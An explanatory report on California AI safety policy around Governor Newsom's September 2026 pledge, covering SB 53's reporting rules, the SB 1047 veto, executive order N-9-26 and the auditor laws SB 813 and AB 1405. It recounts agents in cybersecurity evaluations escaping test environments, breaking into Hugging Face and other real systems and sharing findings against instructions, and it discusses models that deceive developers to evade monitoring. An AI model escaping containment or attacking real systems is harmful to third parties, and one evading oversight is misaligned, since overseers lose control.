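# Governor Newsom's September 2026 statement that he would take further AI safety action before leaving office

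## What did Newsom say, and what AI safety law did California already have?

Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, has governed California since January 2019. In September 2026 he told the news outlet Politico that he would take further action on artificial intelligence (AI) safety before leaving office the following January. Politico published its report on 17 September. Newsom named three options. He could call lawmakers back for a special session, which is limited to subjects the governor chooses. He could also issue an executive order, which is a written instruction to state agencies, or have the agencies use their existing powers.

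Newsom gave no bill or date for the promised action and had not decided to call a session. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters that he had "floated the possibility" of one. On 30 September, his last day to sign or veto the year's bills, he told reporters that California had "to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership". He again left open the possibility of a session, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. By 1 December he still had not called one, but Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that he was describing a session as the ideal way to pass new AI safety bills.

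On Friday 18 September, the day after Politico's report, Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety law by 16 November.

Newsom had only 109 days left in office when Politico published its report. California's constitution limits governors to two terms, and his second ends on 4 January 2027. Xavier Becerra, the Democrat who won the November election, takes the oath of office that day and inherits anything Newsom has started but not finished.

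### Why companies elsewhere watch California

Changes to AI law in California can affect the industry more than changes in most other states, partly because so much of the industry is there. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) says that 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper puts the state's share at about 90% of the national total and also at three times the rest of the country combined. These two figures do not agree, though either would be a large majority. The investment also helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, which gives any governor a reason to be cautious with the companies.

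Companies based elsewhere also have to pay attention to California's rules. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in technology policy, in which California legislates, companies adapt to keep doing business there, and Congress fails to act. Axios expected AI companies to treat California's rules as a de facto national standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits California's 2025 law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. When Newsom spoke, the law had no federal counterpart, and Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) pointed out that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

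### SB 53, the law already in force

The 2025 law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin recounts in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it as a response to a dilemma: a legislature that regulates a fast-moving technology too early may lock in bad rules, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices, obliges them to disclose those practices, and gives the state some means of checking. (Several of the report's contributors have since taken jobs with parties to the argument, including Anthropic, OpenAI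 and the state's own Office of Emergency Services.)

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses two thresholds, computing power and revenue, to determine who has to comply. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither definition depends on where the company has its headquarters.

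The heavier duties fall on the large developers:

| Duty under SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
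| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Leave safety staff free to raise the alarm | Yes | Yes, and run an anonymous internal channel |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The reporting duty is weaker than it looks because of the penalty limits in the bottom row. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, and only the attorney general can sue to collect.

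The law centres on the safety framework, a document in which a large developer sets out how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of using the developer's own models internally, including that a model might get round oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the full text for five years. The Legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. SB 53 made publication compulsory and made large developers liable to a civil penalty under state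 law for breaking their own frameworks.

The company still picks the thresholds, though, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside check on whether it keeps to them. This is the main complaint in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and it quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". ARI is an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, but the statute supports its complaint. A California Assembly committee's version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, and the enacted text contains no such requirement. Two newer laws on outside auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, address part of the problem.

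Because SB 53 provides for so little inspection, whistleblowers matter more. The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. An engineer with no safety duties who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

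### What counts as a catastrophe

Much of SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk", and the definition has two parts that have to hold together. One is scale: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The other is conduct. In that incident the model has to be doing one of the following:

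- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Press summaries have described the statute's definition of catastrophic risk imprecisely. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) puts the threshold at 50 deaths or a loss of over $1 billion, but the statute's casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The article's larger error is to also count any incident involving chemical or biological weapons. Under the statute, a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon poses a catastrophic risk only if harm on the required scale is also foreseeable.

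### An attack that injures nobody

A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office has to produce a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

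Which events developers must report became a pressing question in 2026. In July, OpenAI models that were being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In broad terms, the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a sealed computing environment, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied some data. Nobody was hurt. Whether a developer would have to report such an event depends on whether it fits one of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in SB 53.

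**Tampering with or stealing a frontier model's weights** counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The imagined attack hurt nobody, and the agents broke into someone else's servers without touching a frontier model's weights.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** The conduct fits very well, since the statute lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. But the harm is too small, because a break-in that costs a company $5 million reaches only 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count towards that threshold, but a fall in the victim's share price could not. A lawyer might argue that smaller harm should count if the same attack could foreseeably have caused a billion dollars' worth. That reading seems strained, because a risk of mass harm has hardly materialised until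 mass harm occurs.

**Loss of control of a frontier model** counts under the statute only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The attack therefore falls outside this category, although the ordinary meaning of the phrase fits it exactly.

**Deception of the developer** is the only category that might apply, because it requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

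Each of those conditions is open to argument. An agent that exploits a software flaw to escape its test environment has bypassed a control, but it may not have deceived anyone. The case for deception would be much stronger if the agent falsified its logs to hide what it was doing. The scope of the exception for evaluations is also unclear. A test of hacking skill is not plainly a test designed to elicit deception, so an escape during one could still qualify, though a company would have grounds to disagree. The company also makes the first judgement about whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, because it decides whether to file a report.

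So the developer would have to report the attack if the agents had deceived it and the episode pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise it would not have to tell the state. CalMatters described reportable incidents as only those in which people die or are injured, or a catastrophic risk materialises, which leaves out the deception category. The law therefore covers slightly more than that account suggests, but a serious hacking incident could still go unreported.

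The rest of the statute does not close this gap. The 24-hour rule speeds up reports of critical safety incidents but does not expand the list of what counts as one, so the list still excludes near misses. Members of the public, including a company that was attacked, can also file reports, but the same definition applies to them. A developer's regular summaries of risks from internal use might mention an escape, but they summarize its risk assessments, and the developer can propose its own schedule for sending them. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a broader definition, which covers tampering with or theft of model weights that causes only property damage. That definition determines which employees the law protects, not what a company must report.

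On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld the full range of incidents it knew about, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. On either account, the state was using subpoenas to learn about the kind of events that a broader reporting rule could have required companies to disclose within 15 days.

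In his order of 18 September, Newsom told the Government Operations Agency, which is in charge of drafting the recommendations, to propose a definition of "critical safety incident" that includes loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Neither the agency nor the governor can put such a definition into force alone, because the current one is written into SB 53 and changing it takes a vote of the Legislature. The annual review that SB 53 requires from the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the department can only recommend changes to them.

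## Why did he say it, two years after vetoing a stricter bill?

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill containing several of the measures that he asked his agencies to work on in September 2026. SB 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for emergency shutdown, and would have made them more clearly liable for harm their technology caused, according to CalMatters. Stein and Harris (2025) point out in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that this liability applied only to mass casualties or to damage of more than $500 million, and they call it modest compared with the rules for other industries.

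The bill passed both houses, but it divided the technology industry and the Democratic Party. Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Democrats in Congress such as Nancy Pelosi worried that it would stifle innovation. Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted Newsom to sign it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in Sacramento on this bill and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024. Days before the veto, Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that a decision on such a bill could depend on how persuasive the last caller was.

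Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by their size, without considering whether they operated in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data. He argued that it would therefore apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security and hold back innovation. But he left room for a tougher state law under two conditions. Stein and Harris quote a passage from the veto message in which he accepted that California might have to act alone, "especially absent federal action by Congress", provided that it relied on "empirical evidence and science".

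On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state design workable rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) describes their task as an evidence-based analysis of frontier models and their risks.

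Newsom's experts published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but it favoured policies that would produce better evidence about AI, including more disclosure by developers, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party risk assessment. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, adopted the ideas on disclosure, whistleblowers and incidents but did not require outside assessment. His own experts had therefore recommended outside checks more than a year before he told Politico that he would do more.

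### The summer of 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and described a log of more than 17,000 events. The company found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the public models it hosts, and reported the break-in to law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that day that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

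OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), reports that the models were taking a test of hacking skill, under weaker safeguards than the company applies to its released products, and looked for the answers elsewhere. Agents that should have worked separately shared what they found. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained some private data. Most of the agents already had the answer to their task but wrongly believed it would not be enough, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

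Reports differ on the number of attackers. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) refers to two agents, while Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) gives 700. The lower figure probably counts models, and the higher one counts running copies of those models.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software online, which ran on 15 real systems.

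CalMatters described the models from both companies as having broken away from their testing environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), however, the company had told its models that they had no internet connection when, because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This defence is weaker for the oldest of the three models involved, which continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest model stopped.

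In early September, Anthropic disclosed another hack by one of its models, and Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and that company officials had kept quiet about it, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself, and said that the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

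Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reported that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system.

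On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

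The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan, under which companies could keep training models. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whether or not other companies did.

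Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction correct but said that the details "need working through". The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* questioned how far any of them would go, since they compete fiercely and OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

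On Monday 14 September, President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him that there was too much alarm, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

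Two days later, Newsom gave Politico two reasons for acting. One was the attack: "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this." The other was the Trump administration's tendency "to do absolutely nothing", as quoted in California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026), a reprint of the Politico report. He was exaggerating, because Trump had issued an executive order on AI in June and his government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But Congress had still not passed the kind of law that Newsom had noted was missing when he vetoed the bill.

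### How much the new evidence explains

Newsom's proposals and the details of the July attack mostly fit the explanation that new evidence changed his mind. His order of 18 September asks for a reporting rule that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The attack also weakens his main objection to SB 1047 in 2024, that rules should depend on where and how people use a model. The model mainly responsible was an internal research system that OpenAI had no plans to release, so no customer was using it. A law that applied only to models in high-risk use could have missed it.

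Newsom also had better evidence than in 2024, when much of the argument was about what future models might do. By the end of August 2026 he could read detailed accounts of actual break-ins, written by the companies whose models had carried them out. But the events of July didn't resolve his worry about a false sense of security, because an audit could still reassure the public without making anyone safer.

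The timing fits less well. The Politico interview came eight weeks after OpenAI's admission but only eight days after Coxon's resignation. Newsom may well have been working on a response throughout those eight weeks. He told Politico that he had been talking to legislative leaders, safety advocates and AI laboratory representatives, and OpenAI's full account was only three weeks old. Even so, if he was responding only to the attack, he could have made the same promise in August.

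Newsom had also begun to act on AI safety before the attack. He signed SB 53 in 2025, and in spring 2026 he ordered state officials to recommend new safety certifications for AI companies that want state contracts. The attack may have sped up this shift, and it gave him a more specific problem to address.

### What a presidential run would reward

Most observers expect Newsom to run for president in 2028, and many of them interpret his AI policy with that in mind. But the prospect of running gave him reasons both to regulate AI companies and to leave them alone.

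Campaign fundraising gave Newsom a reason to leave AI companies alone. Jim Ross, a consultant who ran Newsom's first campaign for mayor of San Francisco, estimated in an interview with The San Francisco Standard that a presidential run would cost between $40 million and $100 million, and said Newsom would need California's AI community to contribute (*Newsom had big plans to regulate AI. Trump said*, 2025). More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had already given over $100,000 each to Newsom's campaign against a recall, according to the Los Angeles Times.

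Organised labour, by contrast, pressed for regulation. In February 2026 the national president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, came to Sacramento with state union leaders, some of them from Iowa and other states that vote early in presidential primaries or hope to. They wanted limits on AI in management decisions and workplace surveillance, and notice of job cuts caused by AI. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's federation, warned that union members would have little motivation to canvass for a candidate who ignored the issue. The public also favoured regulation, with 80% of Americans in a September 2025 Gallup poll supporting it even if it slowed innovation, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Be on the right side of history* (2026).

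Until the summer of 2026 Newsom mostly resisted this pressure. Several union-backed AI bills failed in 2025; he vetoed some, and others died in the Legislature. He had already twice vetoed bills to keep human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks. When the unions revived one of the failed bills in 2026, they made a concession to him by dropping a requirement that employers notify workers before using AI to decide on discipline or dismissal. His spokesperson replied that no governor had done more to protect workers from AI "without killing jobs or innovation".

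Besides campaign donations, the state's finances may also help explain this resistance. California expected an $18 billion deficit at the time and depended increasingly on tax revenue from AI. A consultant to an Assembly committee told students that she would not want to be the governor who caused a recession, especially if she might be running for federal office. In May, a Bloomberg columnist wrote that Newsom was still walking "a very fine political line" (Smith, 2026, *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI*).

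By mid-September his political situation looked different. Coxon's warning had frightened a huge audience, and Trump had dismissed it. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was promising a bill to pause AI development, and The Indian Express' *A sick conspiracy* (2026) reported that many Democratic politicians supported stronger rules. If Newsom had kept his 2024 position, he would have sounded closer to Trump than to the voters and rivals he would face in a Democratic primary.

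By the end of September Newsom had also signed laws to protect workers from AI, a subject unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that he was responding to something broader than the events of July, which would fit political motives better than new evidence. It is only weak evidence, though, because he has always signed some AI bills, including 17 in the month before he vetoed SB 1047.

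Opposition to Trump alone does not explain the change either. In November 2024, Newsom was preparing a special session to defend California against the incoming administration, and Trump had promised to revoke President Biden's order on AI safety. Yet AI regulation was not expected to be on the session's initial agenda, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *California's 'Trump-Proofing' Likely Won't Include AI* (2024). Newsom could have opposed Trump on AI then and apparently chose not to.

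The broader problem is that the political explanation fits almost anything he might have done. It could attribute the veto of SB 1047 to a candidate's need for donors and the promise to revive parts of it to his need for primary voters. Ross was already treating the presidential run as a certainty in July 2025, so ambition alone can't explain the shift in September 2026. Something must have changed how much he stood to gain or lose by regulating.

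### The companies moved first

The companies' own change of position is a plausible explanation for Newsom's statement. If he was following them, he would have moved after they did, in the same direction and not much further.

The order of events fits this explanation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its safety tests and risk reports. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

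Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need to slow down. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Amodei then published his essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators. Six days after the essay, Newsom ordered his agencies to recommend a law requiring external safety evaluators at AI companies.

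The companies had a commercial reason to accept such a law. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes many of the people building AI as thinking a slowdown may be necessary, though no single lab can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. A rule that binds every lab reduces that disadvantage. It also makes regulation less risky for a governor. Newsom had worried that SB 1047 would hold back innovation, but that objection is harder to make against outside evaluators when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are promising to let them in.

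But Newsom went beyond what the companies were offering. His order also asks how to require a kill switch, which is not one of Amodei's three steps. The employees' petition was addressed to Washington, and Amodei wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while legislation caught up. Newsom signed two bills on third-party safety checks in the week that ended with Amodei's essay, so lawmakers had agreed on a version of the idea before Amodei and Altman promised to open their companies to evaluators.

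Not all of the industry changed sides. In February, Meta put $65 million into political committees backing candidates friendly to AI, and in September, Huang sided with Trump.

The companies' shift seems to explain the timing better than the attack does, since Newsom spoke four days after Amodei's essay and eight weeks after OpenAI's admission. The attack better explains the order's attention to loss of control. His presidential ambitions probably made him quicker to act, but he would have had much less opportunity if the largest developers had still been fighting outside checks as they did in 2024.

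### Too late, or a sound caution abandoned

Some critics think Newsom should have acted two years earlier. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry". Stein and Harris criticised his decision to convene experts after the veto, comparing it to the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies used research to delay legislation. They complained that the experts' report appeared more than halfway through the legislative year and barely discussed liability. They wrote that Newsom had, intentionally or not, held up serious work on AI liability for at least two years.

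The events of 2026 strengthen the complaint about delay, but SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's kill switch would have helped only if someone had known there was something to stop, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The bill's liability provisions would probably not have applied either, because no published account puts the harm anywhere near $500 million.

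Outside auditors are the most likely to have made a difference. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see its significance. An auditor asking about such lapses might have made the connection, though a periodic audit could easily have come too late.

Other critics think he was right in 2024 and has since backed down. Greenhut, of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made this argument about the order on state contracts in *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules* in spring 2026. He considered SB 1047's demand for "appropriate" safeguards so vague that it invited endless litigation. His colleague Mark Dalton argued that the contracts order brought back many of the vetoed bill's restrictions while giving unelected officials wide discretion, and saw the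 change as a reaction to Trump. Greenhut added that companies need predictable rules, which they will not get if a governor's position changes from year to year and legislators across the country introduce more than 1,500 AI bills in a single session.

Both men wrote before the July attack, so they do not say whether it would justify a change of course. Their worry about vague standards still applies to any new law that requires developers to take "appropriate" precautions. Dalton's complaint about procedure is weaker against the September order. He argued that rules worth having should be able to survive debate in the Legislature, and the order calls for recommended changes to state law, which only the Legislature can make.

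Newsom has not said the veto was a mistake. At the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, he was reluctant to name any regrets from his eight years in office, and the closest he came to one was the length of pandemic school closures, according to California Political Review's *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?* (2026).

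## What could he do without the Legislature, and what has he done?

A California governor can sign an executive order on his own, but it binds only the officials who answer to him. In a 1980 opinion, the California Attorney General's Office described such orders as directives to "subordinate executive officers concerning the enforcement of law". Newsom can therefore tell an agency to start a programme early, write a report or change how it buys software. He can't use an order to make OpenAI admit an inspector or report a wider range of incidents, because either would be a new legal duty for a private company, and creating such duties is the Legislature's job. SCOCAblog's *The Governor's Powers Under the Emergency Services Act* explains that executive officers cannot exercise legislative power without some constitutional justification.

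Governor Jerry Brown ran into this limit when he ordered greenhouse gas emissions cut to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. The Legislature's lawyer, Diane Boyer-Vine, concluded that setting an emissions limit was "a fundamental policy decision that only the Legislature can make". The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank that accused Brown of breaking the law, published her words. Her opinion was legal advice that no court had to follow, but a kill switch requirement would raise much the same problem because it would also set a new standard for private companies.

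In a declared emergency, a governor can do far more. In June 2020, because of the pandemic, Newsom issued an executive order that changed the rules for that November's election and displaced parts of the state's election law. Assembly members James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley sued, and a trial judge barred Newsom from making or amending statutes this way, noting that he had already issued more than 50 orders changing California statutes. In *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021), the California Court of Appeal overturned that ban, holding that the state's Emergency Services Act allows "quasi-legislative" orders in an emergency. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general and now governor-elect, was among Newsom's lawyers.

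Newsom has not declared an emergency over AI. He would have had difficulty justifying one by citing an attack that injured nobody, and the Legislature could have ended both the emergency and any changes he made under it.

Newsom has some leverage over companies because the state buys from them. He used it in order N-5-26, signed on 30 March 2026, which concerns conditions on state contracts, but a company that sells nothing to the state can ignore them. Another order, N-10-26, was closer to a joke. He signed it on 30 September, after the White House had started calling AI "super intelligence", and under it California will keep using the term artificial intelligence. The Governor of California's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), described this as "declaring the obvious".

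### An order for advice and earlier deadlines

The most important step Newsom has taken alone is *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on 18 September. It gives the Government Operations Agency three instructions. Two set early deadlines for carrying out laws he had just signed, and the third calls for advice on new laws. In the preamble, Newsom cites the hacking by AI agents, some of it undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. He also mentions sharing AI's economic gains with workers, but none of the instructions deals with that.

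Some headlines made the order sound stronger than it was. For example, CalMatters published Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (2026) with a summary saying that Newsom had ordered agencies "to develop safety regulations". Kuang's opening sentence accurately describes them as recommendations.

A regulation would bind companies, but the agency can issue one only if a statute authorizes it. Neither law that Newsom's order speeds up lets the agency write safety rules for AI developers. One of them, AB 1405, lets it adopt regulations, but only to carry out that law, which governs auditors. AI companies took on no new duties on 18 September.

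The deadlines are also weaker than deadlines in a statute. The order's final paragraph states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the state, so an outsider can't use the order to sue the agency for missing one of Newsom's dates. If the agency does miss one, the later date in the statute still applies.

### SB 813: auditors that nobody has to hire

Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to do the preparatory work required by SB 813. The law, written by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney of Pleasanton, creates a system for the state to approve independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. The Senate gave the bill final approval 37–0 on 30 August, Newsom signed it on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

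GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, under a summary that describes a new state AI commission. The commission is not in the law. SB 813 gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which has to publish three things:

- what an auditor must submit to apply, including its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use;
- the criteria for approval, covering technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment;
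- the procedures for suspending or removing an organization, for example over a misleading application or poor cybersecurity.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Each approved organization must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance. Its first report is due no sooner than 12 months after approval.

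Under SB 813, no one has to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework".

The law gives developers a modest reason to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Falling short of a standard does not create liability by itself. A careful developer might pay for an audit to have evidence for court, but a developer that expects a bad result has good reason to avoid one.

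The law also lets a developer pay the organization that assesses it, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition rules out the most blatant conflict of interest, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters.

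### AB 1405: a register of auditors

The order's other early deadline, 1 December 2027, concerns AB 1405, a law on auditors' conduct that Newsom also signed in September. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public online register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct on the site.

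AB 1405 requires auditors to pay an annual fee, display their registration number in advertisements, and give each client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Auditors may not seek a job with a client during an audit, or audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not punish employees for whistleblowing. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of these requirements because they already answer to a state board.

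The Legislature weakened these independence rules while it considered the bill. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing any company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The enacted rule on job-seeking applies only during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prevents it.

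It is also unclear which safety tests count as covered audits. SB 813 defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Many of the most useful tests check a model for dangerous abilities, not for compliance with any law. If the same definition applies under AB 1405, evaluators who run only these tests may not need to register.

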